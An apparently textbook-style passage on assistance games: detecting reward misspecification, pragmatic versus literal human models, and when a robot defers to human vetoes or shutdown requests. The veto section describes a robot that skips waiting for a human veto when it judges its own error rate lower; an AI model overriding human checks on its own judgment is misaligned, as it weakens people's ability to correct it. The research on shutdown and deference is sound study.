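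The robot can also check whether any θ explains what the human does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends a 2018 method that keeps a joint belief over θ and the human's rationality β. In its example, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's possible reward functions includes the distance to the table. The push looks almost random under every θ, so the estimate of β falls, and the robot can use this to detect that no θ explains the correction.

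The same method would help the drinks robot that heard 100 answers decided by coin toss. If the robot had started with a 50% probability that the answers were random, and they then split 54 to 46 between the two drinks, it would now favour the random explanation by almost 40 million to 1.

A low β shows that the robot's reward functions fit badly, but it doesn't supply a better one to include in the average, so the designers have to add a rule for this case. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), a robot that shares control with a person hands full control back when no known goal explains the person's movements. The robot then learns the new goal and helps once it is confident that the person is pursuing that goal again.

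Milli and colleagues propose a different test, for a robot that ignores the prior and plans with the θ that makes the orders most likely. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order and checks how often it would have chosen to obey if each order had been the first it heard. With the right features, it should choose to follow almost every first order. If it would have followed fewer, it keeps obeying every order after the initial period. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

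Neither test catches every error. Carey imagines a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The robot predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes Milli and colleagues' test, and then always carries out the bad action. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if it has many reward functions to choose from. Broadening the robot's belief to include more reward functions therefore makes the remaining gaps harder to detect. Their experiments cover only motion planning with a few reward parameters, so they don't show how well the method works with very large sets of possible goals.

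### Robots with the wrong human model

The true θ may be in the prior while the human model is wrong. Malik and colleagues tested this in their kitchen game with three ingredients and four recipes. They trained each robot for one kind of human and then paired it with every kind. The humans either taught the robot or acted as if alone, and either made no mistakes or were Boltzmann-rational. The table gives the share of games in which they made the right dish:

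| Actual human | Pragmatic robot, expects no mistakes | Pragmatic robot, expects mistakes | Literal robot, expects no mistakes | Literal robot, expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no mistakes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Teaches, makes mistakes | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Acts as if alone, no mistakes | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Acts as if alone, makes mistakes | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

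Success depended more on what the human did than on what the robot expected. Averaged over the four robots, success was 94% and 91% with the two humans who taught, and 70% and 41% with the two who didn't. Three of the robots did about equally well overall. The literal robot that expected mistakes did best with the human it was trained for and worst with the other three.

The small differences are probably not meaningful. In the third row, for example, a pragmatic robot scored 0.74, while the literal robot trained for that human scored 0.70. An exact best response to that human would score at least as high as any other robot, so the likely explanation is sampling error.

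These humans were simulated, but Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people played with a pragmatic and a literal robot. The robots did about equally well with two to four recipes, but with five, people made the right dish significantly more often with the pragmatic robot. Ten of the 12 preferred it overall. However, the researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, ten participants had technical backgrounds, and each game lasted only two moves.

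### Is it safer to take people literally?

A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach has to choose which mistake to risk. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that wrongly assuming people teach is never better than wrongly assuming they don't. The cup example shows why. At b = 0.2, a literal robot always brings tea. A pragmatic one brings tea for a teacup and coffee for a mug. The average rewards are:

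| Human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 6 | 10 |
| Acts as if alone | 6 | 2 |

The pragmatic robot earns only 2 in the bottom row because half the tea drinkers take a mug without intending it as a signal, and the robot serves them coffee.

The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic robot is a best response to the teaching human, so 10 is at least 6. Second, the teaching human does at least as well with the literal robot as a human who acts as if alone, so the upper 6 is at least the lower one. Third, the literal robot is a best response to the human who acts as if alone, so 6 is at least 2. These steps work in any game in which the players share a reward. The human can teach imperfectly, as long as teaching doesn't reduce the reward with the literal robot.

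This ranks the two mismatches, but a designer choosing between the robots also needs to know what share of people teach. If that share is q, the pragmatic robot earns 2 + 8q on average and the literal one earns 6, so the pragmatic robot is better if more than half of people teach. If b is above 1/3, both robots respond to the cups in the same way, so the choice doesn't matter.

Milli and Dragan also tested robots on demonstrations by 60 people recruited online. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour could be safe or dangerous. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robots had to guess which of the eight possible reward functions was true.

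As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people vary in how much they teach, which harms the pragmatic robot more than the literal one. Letting the robot estimate how much each person teaches didn't help. Milli and Dragan also show that a human model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse guesses about the reward.

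This is evidence against relying on one detailed model of how people teach. It is weaker evidence about the value of averaging over θ, because Milli and Dragan scored each robot on whether its single most probable reward function was correct. A robot that acts on the mean reward may do well even when its most probable reward function is wrong.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control whether or not its human model is accurate. Because of the inference ceiling, no single cup can get someone coffee from the literal robot at b = 0.2, but anyone who knows what the cups mean can get either drink from the pragmatic robot. A tea drinker who carelessly takes a mug gets coffee once, but can take a teacup the next time.

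Their argument rests on proofs and one computed example, with no human participants. It also assumes that people can work out what their actions mean to the robot. Hadfield-Menell studies a related problem in which the human is still learning which option is best, and shows that a human and robot who communicate through actions can do arbitrarily badly if they use different conventions. A pragmatic robot is therefore the better choice when people understand its conventions or can quickly learn them. For people who are new to the robot and get only one chance, the literal robot is safer unless the designer has good evidence that most of them will teach.

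### People who have forgotten or can't see

The veto calculation treated the human's mistakes as random, with the same ε each time. Real mistakes often have causes, such as something the person has forgotten or can't see. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure a robot in an assistance game respects shutdown requests. Two of them are that the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the robot knows what the human has observed.

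A robot that can identify the cause of a mistake can better judge when to defer. Suppose a person makes the wrong veto decision 5% of the time when they remember how the robot prepares each drink and 50% of the time when they have forgotten, and they are equally likely to have remembered or forgotten. Their average error rate is 27.5%. At p = 0.8, the robot's own chance of being wrong is 20%, which is lower, so a robot that knows only the person's average never waits for a veto. If it can tell when the person remembers, it waits on those occasions and gains 1.5 each time.

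Zhu and colleagues show how an assistant might infer how quickly a person forgets from their behaviour. For each of several possible rates of forgetting, the assistant simulates many versions of what the person might remember. It works out what a sensible person with each memory would do, then gives more weight to the versions that match what the person actually did. Exact inference would have to consider every possible sequence of memories, which soon requires too many calculations.

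In the simulation, the assistant was given the maze and the general way memories decay. It wouldn't have this knowledge with a real person. If someone misremembers in a way that none of its simulated memories allow, the assistant may again become confident in the wrong explanation, as the drinks robot did when its prior left out the right drink.
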